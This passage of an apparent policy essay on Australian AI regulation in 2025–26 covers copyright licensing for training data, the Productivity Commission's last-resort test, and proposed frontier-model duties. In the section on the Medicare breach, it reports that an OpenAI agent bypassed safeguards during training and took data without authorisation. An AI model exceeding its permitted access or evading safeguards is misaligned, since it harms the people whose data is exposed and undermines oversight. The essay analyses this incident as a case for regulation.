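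| 2. Books, music, film and similar | Novels, academic journals, news, recordings | Fairly easy, through direct deals or collecting societies |
| 3. Many websites | Small sites; platforms that do not license their users' posts | Very difficult |

A licensing market is already developing for the second category. The PC listed OpenAI's deal with News Corp, Microsoft's with the academic publisher Informa, and an unnamed developer's with HarperCollins. It wanted the government to leave this market alone.

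The third category is harder, and it probably makes up most of the training data for chatbots. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training text for many language models. There are over 200 million active websites and no register of who owns their contents, and leaving out any one site would make almost no difference to a model. A developer that spent $100 million licensing them all could offer each owner 50 cents, which would not cover the time it takes to find and email the owner. Collecting societies could reduce that cost, but few owners would join for so little money.

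The problem may shrink without a change in the law. Reddit and Stack Exchange already sell AI companies access to their users' posts, and the internet company Cloudflare is building tools that let websites charge for each visit by an AI crawler. If American courts interpret fair use narrowly, developers will need licences there too, and Australia will become more attractive by comparison.

The PC had several doubts about legislating for an exception before these questions were resolved. Free copying could weaken the incentive to create and stop licensing markets from developing. Parliament could not easily limit the exception to the open web, because the same article may appear on a website and in a printed magazine. The most persuasive objection is that an exception would be hard to reverse. If Parliament repealed it after finding that it harmed creators, the repeal would not undo the training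 that had already taken place.

It was also sceptical about extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society licenses everyone's work unless the owner opts out. The society would have to keep records on up to hundreds of millions of websites and divide the payments among their owners. Developers might still prefer to train overseas if they could copy for free there.

Instead, the PC recommended that the government spend three years monitoring licensing of the open web, creators' royalty income and overseas court rulings. If the problems remained, the government "could" set up an independent review. The PC called waiting the "productivity maximising option", but did not estimate the gain from waiting or from the alternatives. Its argument for waiting is stronger against an exception than against helping creators enforce their existing rights. Several creators' groups had asked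 for a rule requiring developers to disclose their training data, because authors cannot sue over copying they don't know about. The PC set out the argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but made no recommendation on disclosure.

Licensing may also be developing more slowly in Australia than the PC's examples suggest. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. One would expect this if developers do nearly all their training elsewhere.

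### Control and payment in 2026

In its response to a Senate inquiry, the government repeated that it was not considering an exception, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). Rowland, in *Remarks*, later welcomed the United Kingdom's decision to "follow suit". But creators still had no new way to get paid. In July, after reports that AI companies had trained on Australian songs without consent, APRA AMCOS took an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures to Parliament House, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

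Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the strongest promise so far in a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests*. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist having control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he added, and promised that Australian law would spell this out. He was less definite in an interview with ABC Sydney, *Radio interview*. Asked whether copyright law would have to change, he said the government would examine that, with legislation to follow early in the new year. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved after the speech.

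Rowland's consultation was then considering three main models, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, and each has trouble meeting the Prime Minister's standard:

- **Statutory licensing** would let developers use works without asking, in return for a payment. Creators would get money but could not refuse.
- **Collective licensing** would let a society negotiate for many creators at once. In the extended version, creators would keep control only if they opted out, which has proved difficult in Europe.
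- **Voluntary licensing** would preserve the right to refuse, but a single songwriter has little bargaining power against a large AI company and may never find out that it copied her work.

The first two models alarmed rights holders. In a letter to Albanese on 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, accused the government of reversing its position. The coalition said the government was considering statutory licences, extended collective licences, licensing quotas and a fund for affected Australians. It argued that these measures would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and several copyright treaties, and would destroy the market for voluntary licences. It also predicted that developers would be unable to export Australian-trained models to the United States or the EU. That prediction is hard to assess while American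 courts are still deciding what US law allows.

The coalition cited the PC in support, saying it had recommended a three-year delay before creating AI copyright exemptions. This overstated the recommendation, since the PC did not say that exemptions should follow. But the PC's advice to wait had become useful to creators, many of whom had attacked it a year earlier for raising the exception.

Later that month, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended paying creators when their work trains AI, making this easier to enforce, and penalising companies that do not comply, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The opposition backed a new way of compensating artists, but the music industry still opposed any changes, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Musicians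 were not objecting to payment, and APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. In The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’*, the musician Paul Dempsey warned that Australia could become a "laundering haven" for AI.

The recommendations do not bind the government. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) wrote in December that a major law firm was also exploring a class action, but that the hard question remained unanswered despite this and the committee's support for payment. In any such case under Australian copyright law, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that the copying took place in Australia.

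## From the National AI Plan to new AI rules, October 2025 to late 2026

In December 2025, while copyright remained unsettled, the government set aside the guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing law, roughly as the PC had advised. Less than a year later it proposed new AI-specific duties and a regulator to enforce them.

### Treasury's review of consumer law

The government had already begun some of the gap analyses the PC wanted. The 2024–25 Budget provided just under $40 million over five years for the safe and responsible use of AI, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. This money funded several reviews. In one, finished in October 2025, Treasury examined how the terms of the Australian Consumer Law apply to products that rely on AI, and whether the law still works for them.

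The Productivity Commission summarised the results in December. Treasury had found it unclear how some definitions apply to AI. In particular, the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify the existing obligations of businesses along the AI supply chain.

Suppose an Australian company sells a home robot that runs on an American developer's model, and a fault in the model causes the robot to injure someone. It is unclear whether the Australian company, the developer or both would count as the manufacturer. MYOB had asked much the same question about the guardrails. Parliament could settle the question with a technology-neutral definition that covers all software. But a clearer definition would mostly help people after they are injured, and would not require anyone to test the model beforehand.

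By December the PC knew of three completed gap analyses: Treasury's, the TGA's review of medical devices, and a health department review that the TGA released as *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025). The health department expected its own legislation to need only minor changes, but it also wrote that where gaps do exist, economy-wide safeguards might help, such as the guardrails the PC opposed. The Reserve Bank and the prudential regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. The PC had said the reviews should cover most of criminal law, but it named no completed review in that area, an omission that became important in 2026.

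### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

DISR, which had proposed the guardrails in 2024, published the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture AI's economic benefits, spread them fairly and keep Australians safe. On safety, DISR said the government would build on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". DISR condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices" in its guidance for businesses.

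This was close to the PC's position but not identical. The PC welcomed the plan but said that an explicit commitment to AI-specific regulation only as a last resort would give firms more clarity. The government had stated a preference for existing law but had not promised to exhaust it first. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also wrote in the plan that AI was likely to "create new and unknown threats" to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the PC's view that few of AI's risks are wholly new.

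A week earlier, on 25 November, ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute in the release *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Australian Government, 2025). The institute is part of DISR, and its job is to monitor and test emerging AI, share what it learns about risks and harms, and work directly with regulators. It can therefore warn a regulator about a dangerous model, but those functions do not include making rules, fining developers, or forcing them to hand over models or report accidents. It would presumably have to rely on developers' cooperation to get models and accident reports.

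### What changed in the PC's final report

The PC gave the Treasurer its final report on 10 December, eight days after the plan came out. The report kept the draft recommendations on gap analyses and on AI-specific regulation as a last resort, but dropped the call to pause the guardrails. The PC did not explain the change, though the obvious reason is that the plan had left nothing to pause. The last-resort recommendation instead named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act, so a government that revived the guardrails would have to show that existing and technology-neutral law could not do the job.

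The PC was fairly complimentary about the guardrails as voluntary guidelines, especially for small firms with no formal risk procedures. It added to its earlier objections to making them compulsory, saying that they regulate processes rather than outcomes and so "do not directly prevent harm". A company can indeed complete every risk assessment and still release a bad product, but a rule about outcomes mostly takes effect after harm has occurred. This works well for frequent, small harms, because firms learn quickly from penalties, but less well for rare and very large ones, because the first case may be the one the law needed to prevent.

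The most useful addition was a guide to the kinds of gap that reviewers might find:

1. **AI creates a new harm, or makes a rare one common.** The government should try technology-neutral law first, as it did for sexual deepfakes.
2. **The law covers a harm but may not apply when AI causes it.** Parliament should clarify the law. Treasury's "manufacturer" problem belongs here.
3. **The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely.** The government should consider stronger enforcement or higher penalties before AI-specific law. The PC's examples included fraud and privacy.
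4. **AI makes it hard to establish who is liable.** The PC thought the answer would vary from case to case and that the guardrails were too rigid to supply it.

On the fourth kind, the PC mostly raised questions, asking whether the law might treat an AI model as a person's "agent" and whether opaque models would make causation harder to prove. It said a full treatment was beyond the scope of its inquiry, but accepted that some liability problems might need AI-specific rules once a review had shown that the problems existed.

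The final report also broke down the PC's count of AI laws in the 38 OECD countries. The 35% of GDP under broad AI-specific laws comes mainly from EU members and South Korea, but it also includes Colorado because the PC divided American GDP by state. Another 16% comes from places with narrow laws, including Japan and California. The 49% from places that have passed no AI law includes countries with bills before parliament, some of them stalled. Places with neither a law nor a bill account for 28%.

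The PC reasonably concluded that there was no consensus for Australia to follow. But shares of GDP are a crude guide to which rules matter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts as a narrow law in one state, yet several of the world's leading AI developers are based there. An Australian rule that closely matched it would probably add little to those developers' costs.

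### The Prime Minister's standards

The Australian Government kept to the plan for several months. In March 2026 it published expectations for large AI data centres, but these were not yet mandatory. In April, responding to a Senate committee's report on AI, it said its approach would continue to build on existing law.

On 15 July Albanese announced that "Australian Standards for AI" would bring those expectations into one mandatory framework. The next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. They would also have to minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. He aimed to introduce legislation early in 2027.

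Albanese also changed who was in charge. On the day of the speech, he created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the standards, working with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton. He described the previous approach as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", which also reasonably describes the PC's gap analyses. Chalmers, who had led the discussion at the Roundtable, would be responsible for AI's role in the productivity agenda.

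AAP's *Getting this right: Labor unveils blueprint for AI* called the speech a shift away from the government's light-touch approach. In *Television interview*, an interviewer asked Albanese what was driving the "switch to more central control", and he replied that the government could either let AI take its course "without any control or regulation" or shape it. His answer left out the option his government had chosen in December, regulating AI through existing law. But the speech did not revive the guardrails. Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. The Business Council's chief executive gave a similar warning that month.

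Albanese reported in *Press conference* that the state and territory leaders had agreed, at a later meeting of National Cabinet, to work on the new laws. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began consulting on the details. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) proposes requirements for large data centres and separate conditions for AI training, which cover safety and security, investment in local skills and research, and support for creators. PM&C presented the standards as a complement to the National AI Plan and to AI safety priorities that include a digital duty of care and better privacy safeguards. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, including Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio, had announced those priorities in *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

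### The Medicare breach and the proposed regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public-facing website that publishes Medicare statistics. The model had bypassed safeguards during training, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It later apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

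The government first ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, a technology-neutral step. The Queenslander's *Experts urge regulation as AI hack sounds alarm* (2026) reported that experts wanted urgent action on AI regulation, and some wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. It is not clear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

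On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It would enforce new duties under the planned standards, and the government would set it up through legislation. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) listed three of the duties:

- Companies must allow independent evaluation of their models.
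- They must maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
- They must notify the government rapidly of incidents.

*Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (White) also lists risk assessments and ongoing disclosure of the companies' safety and security frameworks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. A developer that refused to let the institute examine a model could face penalties, which would fill the main gap in the institute's role. The government had not said how large the penalties would be.

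On the same day the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted them all, though several were only to consider a measure. One was mandatory reporting of incidents and misaligned behaviour, which Albanese had now adopted as policy. Another was criminal law reform, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The government did not release the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

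The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, did not object to the testing, but Information Age reported that it wanted clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Later that month, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations, none of them binding on the government.

### Applying the last-resort test

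None of the new duties was law by the end of November 2026. The PC completed its report before the government proposed any of them, but its test is fairly easy to apply to them. The test is whether a measure is AI-specific and, if so, whether a review has found a gap that neither existing law nor a technology-neutral rule could fill.

| Measure | Status | AI-specific? | Gap shown? | Could a neutral rule work? |
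|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water duties for large data centres | Under consultation | Partly, since data centres do other work too | Mainly a lack of national consistency | Yes, for any large user |
| Conditions for AI training | Under consultation | Yes | Not for local investment; arguably for safety | For some conditions |
| Frontier duties and regulator | Announced, needs legislation | Yes | Partly, by the Medicare breach | Probably for reporting, but not for model testing |
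| "Failure to prevent" offence | Option to consider | Yes, as described | Possibly, in criminal law | Perhaps, if it covered all automated systems |

The case for AI-specific rules is weakest for the data centre duties. A new aluminium smelter can also strain the grid, and the PC had used AI's energy demands as an example of a problem that is not unique to AI. Making every large new user pay for its grid connection would address the same harm. The best argument for a special rule is that data centres are growing quickly and developers want one set of national requirements, but this is an argument about speed and convenience. The condition that AI companies invest in local skills and research is harder to judge, because it is closer to a contribution in return for building in Australia than a response to a harm.

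The frontier regulator is a much better candidate. The breach happened during training, when no Australian business was using the model, so a regulator reviewing how its own industry uses AI would probably never have looked at it. The PC's test allows AI-specific rules only for "use cases of AI", and that wording fits this kind of accident poorly. Good Ancestors had warned in 2025 that nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models, and its survey included agents exceeding their authority among the threats. The three-month silence also suggests existing arrangements did not warn the government promptly.

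The regulator would also avoid some of the PC's objections to the guardrails. It would cover a small number of developers, not the banks and software companies that use their models, so Westpac would not have to prove the same thing to two regulators. Pre-release testing resembles the design rules for imported cars, the PC's example of where technology-neutral law is not enough.

There is also a good case that the government abandoned the test. The PC wanted agencies to complete and publish their reviews before ministers chose a remedy. Albanese announced the regulator on the day he released the recommendations, and withheld the analysis behind them. Nobody outside government can check whether the reviewers considered a technology-neutral alternative, and at least one was available. Parliament could require any company to tell the owner within a few days when its software enters someone else's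 system without permission, whether the cause was an AI agent or a badly written script. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. The duties he announced also regulate processes, and the PC's newest objection to the guardrails was that they did the same.

The case for testing frontier models seems strong enough to meet the test, because a technology-neutral rule about outcomes would not let anyone examine a dangerous model before it caused harm. The case for AI-specific incident reporting is weaker. If the government met the test, it did so by accident, because it skipped the procedure that would have let it demonstrate either case.

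The cost would depend on how developers react. A few large companies could easily afford the paperwork, but if Australian testing were slow, they might release new models here later. The PC expected most of AI's economic benefits to come from using models, so long delays could cost far more than compliance. The government could limit this risk by accepting tests done overseas. It also needs a precise definition of "frontier", much as DISR needed one for general-purpose AI in 2024.

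A frontier regulator's narrow scope would leave out a borrower refused a home loan by a bank's model, because that model is probably nowhere near the frontier. Without the guardrails, she depends on the government's consumer and privacy priorities, and on whether someone completes a gap analysis of anti-discrimination law.
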